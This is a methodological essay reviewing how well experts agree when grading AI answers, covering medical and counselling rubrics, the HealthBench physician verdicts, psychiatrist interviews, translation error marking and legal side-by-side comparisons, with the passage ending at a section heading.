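Rubrics for AI answers often turn facts into yes-or-no criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports how well graders agreed on such criteria for 631 texts written by medicine and economics students. The graders were doctoral students and student assistants, so the results apply only loosely to experts judging chatbot answers. But the same graders judged both specific facts and general quality in the same texts, which few studies of AI answers have done.

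In the four medical tasks, graders decided whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis (yes or no) and scored the coherence of the text from 0 to 3. The total is an average that the researchers calculated from all criteria except an initial check that the student had made a serious attempt:

| Case | Alpha, diagnosis named | Alpha, coherence | Alpha, calculated total |
|---|---|---|---|
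| Breathing problems on Mount Everest | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Declining vision | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Spider bite | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Ear infection in a toddler | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Graders agreed more about the diagnosis than about coherence in the first two cases, which fits the common belief. They agreed almost equally about both for the spider bite, and more about coherence for the ear infection.

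In the spider-bite case, graders agreed more about whether the student had mentioned a therapy than about explanations or symptoms. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.59 to 0.93 on the six criteria about mentioning a therapy. It was 0.46 and −0.02 on two that asked for an explanation of the affected organs and systems, and 0.32 and 0.09 on two about organ-specific symptoms. The same three people marked all ten criteria, which were all yes-or-no questions about medicine. A grader can search a text for a treatment, but graders have to decide for themselves how much explanation is enough.

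These alphas probably overstate the graders' agreement somewhat. If a grader decided that a student had not made a serious attempt, every other criterion automatically received the lowest value, so a few empty texts are enough to raise agreement on every criterion.

Graders agree more on the total than on individual criteria because the total averages many criteria, so one grader's leniency on the diagnosis can cancel out the same grader's severity on a therapy. Baumartz and colleagues take the high agreement on the total as a sign that graders agree more on a holistic assessment, but no grader gave a holistic verdict.

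### Omissions and seriousness

Separate ratings of omissions are rare. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025), five people rated AI answers for completeness and clarity. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.37 for completeness (95% CI 0.13 to 0.56) and 0.22 for clarity (0.07 to 0.35). Completeness may be a little easier to agree on, but the intervals overlap widely, and both values are well below the German physicians' 0.60 for correctness.

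Seriousness is harder to study because the worst faults tend to be rare. Google researchers ran into this problem when they studied whether answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model, could worsen health inequities. Their paper, *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), defined six kinds of bias, such as stereotyped language or information that is inaccurate for some groups. Three physicians from a panel of eleven and three health equity experts from a panel of nine rated each answer to 240 questions as having no bias, minor bias or severe bias.

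Pfohl and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread verdicts evenly over the categories. Agreement was generally poor by alpha and modest by Randolph's kappa. Physicians had the highest or tied for highest agreement by Randolph's kappa, while health equity experts did by alpha.

Much of this reversal could come from how often each group reported bias. Physicians reported it in 7.8% of their ratings on these questions and health equity experts in 22%. If both groups had reported bias at random at these rates, two physicians would still agree on 86% of answers, for a Randolph's kappa of 0.71, and two health equity experts on 66%, for a kappa of 0.31. The physicians would look much more reliable by this measure only because they reported bias less often, while alpha would be about zero for both groups.

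The kappa paradox can also mislead in the other direction, making agreement look low when raters usually give the same score. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians gave identical scores to 83–87% of the tags that AI models had assigned to health questions, but kappa was only between 0.00 and 0.18. Measuring whether experts agree on serious faults requires a sample that contains enough of them.

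Agreement also depended on the form of the question. Pfohl and colleagues showed raters pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race. Physicians agreed with one another more than health equity experts did, by both Randolph's kappa and alpha, about whether the ideal answers should differ and whether the actual answers did. On whether the answers were biased, the two groups had similar kappas, and the health equity experts had the higher alpha.

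### The same counsellors on facts and overall quality

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, tested the common belief most directly. They took 100 questions from an online counselling forum and collected four answers to each, from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. Five mental health professionals, from a pool of 100, rated all four answers to a question without knowing who or what had written them. They scored factual consistency from 1 to 4 and the other aspects below from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated alpha for each question and averaged the results:

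| Aspect | Alpha | Lowest and highest average among the four sources | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.83 | 2.72, 4.22 | 38% |
| Overall quality | 0.82 | 2.60, 4.29 | 42% |
| Specificity to the person's situation | 0.82 | 3.29, 4.63 | 34% |
| Factual consistency | 0.75 | 2.92, 3.70 | 26% |
| Toxicity | 0.72 | 1.36, 2.56 | 30% |

The professionals agreed slightly less about facts than about overall quality or even empathy. This doesn't mean that facts are harder to judge, because agreement coefficients fall when the items being rated differ less, and the sources differed least on the two aspects with the lowest alphas. The three chatbots' average scores for factual consistency were all between 3.52 and 3.70, so the main difference raters could agree on was that the human therapists did worse. But if experts reliably agreed more about facts, a study of this size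 should have shown some sign of it.

In pilot studies, some of the professionals said they were unsure about factual consistency and about whether an answer gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, but not about any other aspect. Li and colleagues therefore added an "I am not sure" option to those two questions. They also kept the medical advice question to yes or no, because they thought raters would struggle to grade severity consistently.

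High agreement on overall quality can hide a serious fault. Llama 3.3 had the highest overall score, but the professionals flagged 14% of its answers for unauthorized medical advice, twice the rate for GPT-4. A preference label based on overall quality would usually favor Llama and would not record the flag.

A much larger dataset, MentalAlign-70k, appears at first to support the belief. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had three experts with psychiatric training rate ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations on seven attributes. Four LLM judges, which are language models used to grade other models' answers, rated the same replies. Badawi and colleagues call four attributes cognitive and three affective, and conclude that LLM judges are most reliable on cognitive ones such as guidance. The table gives the range of the judges' ICCs for consistency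 with the experts, and the difference between the highest and lowest of nine models' average scores from the experts:

| Attribute | Type | ICC with the experts | Spread of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 0.86–0.92 | 1.44 |
| Guidance | Cognitive | 0.85–0.95 | 1.44 |
| Empathy | Affective | 0.84–0.91 | 0.98 |
| Helpfulness | Affective | 0.73–0.90 | 1.52 |
| Understanding | Affective | 0.36–0.87 | 0.82 |
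| Relevance | Cognitive | 0.31–0.73 | 0.81 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 0.26–0.69 | 0.50 |

Cognitive attributes rank both highest and lowest on agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The spread of the models' scores predicts the ICC better than the type of attribute does. On safety, every model averaged between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left both experts and LLM judges little difference to rank.

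These ICCs compare LLM judges with experts and use averages over whole models, so they are only indirect evidence of how well two experts would agree about one reply. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tested an LLM judge against clinicians on AI-written case reports, is also only indirect evidence. The judge's and clinicians' scores were within two points of each other on a ten-point scale in 23 of 30 comparisons for factuality, 24 for clinical coherence and 26 for omissions. With so few comparisons, those counts are practically the same.

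### When nobody rates the facts

Some expert panels rate only aspects of quality, so their results can't directly test whether experts agree more about facts. They do show how poorly experts can agree on quality, and whether rating its parts separately improves agreement. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 Japanese-language sessions in which one AI played the counsellor and another the client. The experts scored each session from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for overall quality and for four skills from motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change.

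For overall quality and three of the skills, including empathy, the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26. Under the normal model used earlier, two experts would put about 56% to 58% of random pairs of sessions in the same order. The figure could be somewhat higher, because this form of the ICC also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Ratings of the separate skills were no more reliable than ratings of overall quality.

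The fourth skill, softening "sustain talk" (what clients say in favor of staying as they are), had an ICC of 0.03. The simulated clients showed little resistance, so the counsellor had hardly anything to soften. Experts will score a skill if it is on the form, even if the session gave no occasion to use it.

Kiuchi and colleagues also report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel's average on the other four scales. Those values correspond to about 15 raters per session, but each session had only eight to ten. With nine raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.69 to 0.76.

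A total score can make agreement look better than it is on the criteria that matter. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to six essays by school students and 24 by language models. The ICC for a single reader was 0.61 for the total out of 100 points, but only 0.19 for creative content, 0.16 for creative expression and 0.09 for natural Korean phrasing. One reader gave every model a higher average for natural phrasing than the students, while another gave every model a lower one.

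The total was more reliable partly because it included marks for formal correctness, where the models clearly outscored the students. The models' essays received full marks for spelling and related conventions in all 72 ratings, and for suitable register in 70. These two criteria accounted for 45% of the models' 18-point lead. A developer choosing between two AI essays would learn almost nothing from these two criteria and would have to rely more on others, such as phrasing, on which the readers disagreed.

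Agreement can vary as much between two aspects of quality as between facts and quality. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists' ratings had an alpha of 0.66 for one model's textbook summaries, 0.49 for the relevance of the papers the system had found, and 0.05 for its quiz questions.

### Errors that experts miss together

Experts can also agree because few or none of them noticed a mistake. Pfohl and colleagues put nine questions about racial misconceptions in medicine to Med-PaLM 2. In one answer, the model repeated a false belief that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness. Only one of the five physicians and one of the five health equity experts who read it reported bias. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended older formulas for kidney function, which adjust for race, over the newer ones doctors are now advised to use. In each group, at most three of the five raters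 reported bias in any one answer.

The raters were looking for bias rather than errors in general, though their list included inaccuracy about a particular group. They also worked quickly, taking a median of just over a minute per item in both groups. Time seems to matter, since in the study by Li and colleagues, the half of the professionals who spent longer marked more sentences as medical advice.

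If most experts overlook an error, a majority vote will discard the reports from those who noticed it. Suppose each of five experts independently has a one-in-five chance of noticing a mistake. A majority would catch it only 6% of the time, but at least one expert would notice it 67% of the time. For rare factual errors, it may be better to have someone check every report than to take a vote, although this also means checking false alarms. Pfohl and colleagues found that the reported rate of bias rose when one vote was enough and fell when they required a majority.

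Tone can cause many raters to miss the same error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had crowdworkers look for errors in AI answers that varied in assertiveness. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors in assertive answers than those answers contained. They were not experts, and a physician would presumably notice a confidently stated mistake about a common drug. Outside their own specialty, however, experts may know little more than crowdworkers do.

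A reference answer, like the flashcards the German physicians saw, helps raters notice errors they would otherwise miss. But the reference may be out of date, which can lead raters to make the same mistake.

### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation researchers have long asked experts to mark errors instead of giving overall scores. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error in a text and record its type and severity. A common weighting counts a minor error as 1 point and a major one as 5, and a system's score is its average number of points.

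Two translators can give a text the same score without agreeing on a single error. If one marks a mistranslated verb as a major error, and the other doesn't mark the verb but marks five awkward phrases as minor errors, both give the text 5 points. Over thousands of sentences such differences tend to average out, so a ranking of systems can be stable enough to choose the best one even if the individual marks vary. But training a model on the marks themselves requires translators to highlight the same words.

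In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators use MQM to score leading systems from a translation competition. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the official one, which was based on crowdworkers' overall scores, and it placed human translations clearly ahead of machine output. The raters had changed along with the method, so the difference can't be attributed to error marking alone. The new ranking also isn't necessarily more repeatable just because it is more plausible.

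### Where agreement falls

No panel of experts in these studies considered all four questions for the same answers. The sharpest drop in agreement within a single panel came with the spider bite, where experts agreed more about whether a text mentioned a specific therapy than about whether an explanation was sufficient. Both would normally count as factual criteria. Agreement therefore seems to fall once experts have to decide how much an answer should contain, even if they aren't asked to judge its overall quality.

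Experts agree more about facts than about quality most reliably when they can check a specific statement against a trusted source, the subject is within their own field, and the set of answers includes a fair number of errors. The German physicians had most of these advantages and reached a kappa of 0.61, which under the simple error model described earlier would make each verdict worth a little over 60% of a perfect one. Without these advantages, experts apply their own standards to "factual accuracy", as they do to other aspects of an answer, and may agree about it less than about empathy. This is more likely with current chatbots because when answers contain few plain errors, verdicts on accuracy depend more on what the answers leave out.

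## Why experts disagree: interviews and the breakdown of variance

Two experts may score the same answer differently because one of them made a mistake, or because they read the rating scale differently, pictured different people asking the question, or hold different views about what makes a good answer. A developer can collect more labels to outweigh mistakes, reword the scale or describe the person asking more fully, but none of this would settle a conflict of views. Two research teams looked for the main cause of disagreement over medical AI answers. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score chatbot answers and then interviewed them, while Borgohain and Mariathas statistically analysed the verdicts of 186 physicians. The psychiatrists differed widely in how they scored, but in the larger study it hardly seemed to matter which physician gave the verdict.

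### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. In one message about drinking, the writer only hints at a changed after-work routine. In another, the writer admits to drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 answers. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. They then independently scored all 360 answers on eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score:

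| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
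| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are poor by Cicchetti's thresholds. The psychiatrists agreed no better about correctness than about empathy. They seem to have agreed less about correctness than about active listening, although the two confidence intervals overlap. The pooled ICC of 0.269 is higher than six of the eight, probably because pooling counts differences between factors as real differences. For example, all three psychiatrists gave higher average scores for harm than for boundaries, which alone raises the pooled ICC.

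Jafari and colleagues compared topics by measuring how far each answer's three scores lay from their mean. The average distance was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. Answers about hallucinations were marginally more disputed than those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598), although Jafari and colleagues write in their abstract that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other topic. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% CI 0.02 to 0.26), and most other gaps between topics are smaller because ADHD was the least disputed of the ten.

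Disagreement also depended on the chatbot. GPT-5's answers caused the most disagreement about boundaries and Grok-4's the most about empathy, so a reliability estimate based on one chatbot may not hold for another.

### Three outlooks

After the scoring, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked "could this hurt someone?" and passed most answers that did no active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the person might close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and stage of life, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another.

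The interviews best explain the scores for boundaries. C gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 (92%). C's reason was that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

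Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree on principle, not because of measurement error. They think more calibration would produce conformity, and averaging would produce scores that match nobody's judgment. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist and coauthor, calls the disagreement "structural" in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).

### How much of it is strictness

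C gave 92% of answers the same score for boundaries. Random mistakes would not produce that pattern, so C was evidently following a rule. But a rule that gives nearly every answer the same score acts as a difference in strictness, which cancels out when one person compares two answers.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries (−0.20) as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. Their own ICC contradicts this. It can be positive only if the raters' scores rise and fall together on average, and its confidence interval (0.051 to 0.123) lies entirely above zero. Alpha turned negative because the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be almost −1, even though neither rater's scores depended on the answers. Jafari and colleagues also note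 that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so we would expect a figure close to this even if their scores were unrelated.

The averages in the table and the distributions that Jafari and colleagues describe allow a rough estimate of the consistency ICC, which ignores differences in strictness between experts. On the boundaries scale, it was probably between 0.2 and 0.3, more than twice the published figure. Differences in strictness made up over half of the total variance on that scale.

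Adjusting for strictness matters much less for correctness, and differences in strictness can't explain why the psychiatrists agreed so poorly about it. B and C had almost identical averages. The consistency ICC would be no higher than about 0.30, even if each psychiatrist's scores varied as little as whole-number scores with that psychiatrist's average can. Under the normal model used earlier, two of these psychiatrists would put only 57% to 60% of random pairs in the same order of correctness.

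Similarity among the answers may explain some of the low reliability, since all three psychiatrists gave average correctness scores near 4. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports an extreme case in which two AI raters both scored one model near the maximum, but their ICC for that model was −0.12.

### Which way the harm scales run

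Jafari and colleagues define the two harm scales one way in their appendix and interpret them the opposite way in their results. In the appendix rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The likelihood scale also runs from near-certain harm at 1 to none at 5. In the results section, however, they treat higher scores as more harm. They conclude from C's high scores that C found the answers both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did, and they present this as evidence of a coherent outlook.

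The rubric is the better guide, because the psychiatrists saw its descriptions next to every answer. If they followed it, C considered the answers least harmful, B considered them most harmful, and A, who put safety first, was in between. This could still fit the interviews if, for instance, B counted a cold answer as harmful. But the scores don't confirm a psychiatrist's outlook if it can be made to fit either result.

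C scored boundaries and empathy much lower than B did but matched B on correctness and nearly matched B on relevance, so C was not strict in general.

### Is the disagreement principled?

The interviews are good evidence that A and C hold different views about disclaimers, because each stated a rule that accounts for the scores they gave. Jafari and colleagues don't report a comparable rule for correctness. They interviewed the psychiatrists after the scoring and asked why their ratings had differed, and a thoughtful professional can usually find a good reason for a score, even one given in haste.

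Some of the disagreement about boundaries may also come from the scale. Its description of a 2 combines "no disclaimer" with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, when warranted, a referral to professional care. An answer that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and recommends a therapist fits neither level. C judged such answers by the missing disclaimer and A by the referral. If A and C had rated disclaimers and referrals separately, they might have agreed on whether each was present and differed only about how much a disclaimer matters.

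B seems to have used the scales differently again. B's averages for all eight factors lay between 3.54 and 3.96, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90. This suggests that B formed one overall impression of each answer and repeated it across the form. (For C the same correlation was only 0.05, but C's boundaries scores hardly varied, so they could not correlate strongly with anything.)

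Raters A and C differ in their views about AI, but also in training, experience and habit. With only three raters, nobody can tell how much their views contribute to their disagreement. Jafari and colleagues chose the three for their diversity, so three psychiatrists from the same clinic might have agreed more. The researchers call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

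Another group of specialists also agreed less about accuracy than about empathy, which suggests that the panel wasn't unusual. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated 288 answers by a chatbot and by clinicians, with three raters per answer. The ICC for the average of three raters was lowest for clinical accuracy, at 0.22, and highest for empathy and actionability, at 0.59. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these correspond to about 0.09 and 0.32 for a single rater.

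The researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists in the audience at a meeting of the American Psychiatric Association. According to Stanford HAI, their responses on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly. This makes it unlikely that the three original raters were just unusual, but it doesn't show why psychiatrists disagree, because an audience would split evenly whether its members held firm, conflicting views or were guessing.

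### How HealthBench works

Borgohain and Mariathas had far more raters. Their data come from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain the scoring in *JHealthBench-L*. Each conversation ends with a user message that the chatbot has to answer. Each criterion carries points, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for an error or a danger. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the total of their points divided by the sum of all the positive points. Suppose an answer can earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 8 for recommending a painkiller that could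 do harm. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the painkiller but doesn't ask about other symptoms scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 0.13.

Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. To check the automatic grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met these 34. The resulting file contains 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Most cases (94%) were judged by exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

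Physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time, so this rate of disagreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently judge answers on 911 conversation-specific criteria. The two agreed on 75.6% of them. This is slightly lower than in the first case, but the kappa was higher, at 0.51, because "met" and "not met" were about equally common.

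### Breaking down the verdicts

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 if the physician considered the criterion met and 0 if not. Their mixed model starts from the average verdict, about 0.76, and adds one adjustment for the physician and one for the criterion. A lenient physician gets a positive adjustment, and so does a criterion that most answers meet. The model treats the two kinds of adjustment as draws from separate distributions and estimates the variance of each. Physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is unexplained by either adjustment.

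A share of 2.4% is small but corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. Where an average physician passes 76% of answers, a moderately strict one passes about 69%. (Borgohain and Mariathas call the 2.4% an ICC as well. For the psychiatrists, the ICC was the share of variance that came from the answers, so a low value was bad. Here it is the share that comes from the raters, so a low value is good.)

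The published figures allow a rough division of this remainder into disagreement and real differences between answers. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate of disagreement, or 0.11, which is 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Borgohain and Mariathas also mention that a separate adjustment for each combination of physician and criterion takes over half of the criterion's share and leaves the remainder unchanged. Together, these figures give the following picture:

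| Source of variance | Published share | Rough division |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | 2% general strictness |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 8% differences in how often answers meet it, 8% physicians' own readings of it |
| Remainder | 81.8% | 31% differences between answers that physicians agree on, 51% disagreement about individual cases |

How a physician interprets a particular criterion therefore matters about three times as much as how strict they are in general. But most disagreement is specific to individual cases. For example, one physician passes an answer on emergency referral and another fails it, though neither is consistently stricter about emergencies.

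### Wording and middling answers

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that predict which cases physicians disagree on. The criterion itself explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement. Physicians disagreed most often on the group of criteria about asking for missing information (30.0%) and least often on the group about hedging (19.2%). The rate for emergency referrals was 25.8%, a little above the overall rate, which fits the psychiatrists' greater disagreement about suicide. Specialty made little difference, since none of 300 pairwise comparisons between medical fields was significant. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual records lowered the overall rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

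If experts agree more about facts than about quality, they should disagree more on value-laden criteria than on factual ones. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the content of the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. Physicians did disagree more when a larger share of a criterion was normative, but the odds of disagreement rose by only 22% for each standard deviation increase in that share. Together, the normative share, the length of the criterion and the length of the answer explained 1.2% of the variation.

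This is weak support for the common belief, though the test was not strong. The models classified 70% of the criteria as normative by majority vote, which left few factual ones for comparison. They also disagreed about which criteria were normative, and the share each model classified that way ranged from 71% to 91%.

Disagreement was highest for answers of middling quality. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases among answers that passed nearly everything, compared with 38.5% among answers that passed less than half the time. The fitted curve falls again toward clearly bad answers. Part of this peak is arithmetic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same verdicts that define disagreement. If two physicians judge a case and only one passes it, they have disagreed by definition. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, the share of variance that quality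 explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, but the effect remained.

### Missing context

Someone who asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen may have kidney disease and not mention it. One physician may assume a healthy adult and pass an answer that just says yes, while another may think of kidney patients and fail it. Psychiatrist B described the same problem with rating answers: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

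Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was reducible if more information would have resolved it, as with missing context or an ambiguous question. It was irreducible if medicine itself has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases from these conversations:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
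|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% CI 0.82–1.25) |
| Some reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% CI 2.13–3.06) |

Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often physicians disagreed. This is plausible because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should include that uncertainty. Missing information roughly doubled the rate of disagreement. In a separate set of labels, disagreement was also higher where physicians had judged the context insufficient (35.3%) than where they had judged it sufficient (25.8%).

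The comparison doesn't prove that missing context was the cause. Borgohain and Mariathas did not hold the criterion constant. The criteria that caused the most disagreement were about asking for more information, and these probably come up most often in conversations that lack it. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other source.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect more directly. Online workers compared pairs of AI answers to 100 underspecified questions, such as "Is coffee good for you?". Some saw only the question, while others also saw follow-up questions with answers, for example that the person asking has high blood pressure. Agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points with the added context, and workers cited style less often as a reason for their choices.

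Some of even this modest gain may have come from a more structured task rather than from the context itself, because workers who received the context had to start by checking whether each answer respected every detail. The workers were also not experts. A physician might gain more from learning that a patient has kidney disease, because a physician knows its implications.

### Why the two studies seem to contradict each other

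On the boundaries scale, differences in strictness accounted for over half of the variance among the psychiatrists, compared with 2.4% among the HealthBench physicians. This doesn't mean that psychiatrists are more opinionated than other doctors, because the psychiatrists used a five-point scale and the physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts. Two experts who both find an answer acceptable can still rate it 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, but they would give the same yes-or-no verdict.

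The questions differed as well. Raters answering "Boundaries and disclaimers" had to give a view about what chatbots should do. A HealthBench criterion describes something an answer should or should not contain, and physicians had approved the 34 consensus criteria before anyone used them for grading. If a group had discussed C's rule in advance, the group would probably have adopted or dropped it, and either way the raters would have differed less.

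Physicians can also disagree earlier, when they write the criteria. Hisada and colleagues found contradictions among HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria. In one conversation, an answer would both gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. Another criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid. The score from such criteria would not make sense even if two physicians agreed on whether an answer met them.

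Estimates of how much experts differ in strictness also depend on the statistical model. The HealthBench model has a single adjustment per physician for all criteria, so a physician who is strict about referrals and lenient about hedging can look average. If each psychiatrist's scores are likewise averaged across all eight factors, the variance of their strictness is 0.08, compared with 0.82 on the boundaries scale alone. Psychiatrist C's high scores for harm, for example, largely offset low scores for boundaries and empathy. In HealthBench, such differences show up only with a separate adjustment for each combination of physician and criterion, and these adjustments account for about 8% of the variance.

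Three raters are also too few to establish how much psychiatrists in general differ in strictness. On the boundaries scale, the three raters' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If strictness is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 5.7, and the upper limit exceeds the length of the scale. The estimate from 186 physicians is far more precise, but it applies only to those 34 criteria.

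### What repeat ratings could settle

Neither study had anyone judge the same item twice, so neither can separate lasting differences of opinion from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that chance variation within physicians could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance, but they base this on a study of pathologists. When those pathologists saw the same biopsies again, they repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

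*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of inconsistency in 16 crowdworkers who labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The workers contradicted themselves on 26% of the texts and disagreed with one another on 33%. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so both figures are probably higher than usual. Because individual workers were so inconsistent, much of the disagreement between them would have occurred even if they had held the same views.

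Repeat ratings can show a developer how much of the disagreement lasts, but the developer still has to ask the experts what it is about. Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to repeat their own verdicts on subjective texts and change them on ambiguous ones. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not predict how stable the verdicts were. The researchers also agreed poorly about the categories, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

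## Rubric scores against side-by-side choices

Explicit criteria helped doctors agree about hospital notes, but those doctors never chose between two records. Preference labels come from such choices, so a developer needs to know whether experts do better by scoring each answer with a rubric or by picking the better of two. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with practising lawyers. It mainly measured whether the lawyers' verdicts put answers in the order of quality the researchers had intended, rather than whether the lawyers agreed with each other. Side-by-side choices recovered that order far better than rubric scores did.

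### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

The 30 tasks come from a private collection by Harvey, a legal AI company, and include drafting a closing checklist and finding weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Legal experts had already written a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. Some criteria award points for content, structure or style, and others deduct them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

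Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions of each answer at each level.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between the two methods from task to task, and nobody used both on the same task. For a rubric task, a lawyer scored one answer from each level. For a comparison task, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs and had to choose the better answer in each, even if neither seemed better. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices, or about 17 scores per level and 17 choices per pair of levels in each task.

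| | Rubric scores | Side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favored the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" after pooling | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" after pooling | 53% | 83% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" after pooling | 57% | 97% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
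| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

In the first row, equal rubric totals count as half a success. For the other rows on quality, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task. They averaged the rubric scores at each level and used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the choices into one score per level.

### Why one gap is so much wider

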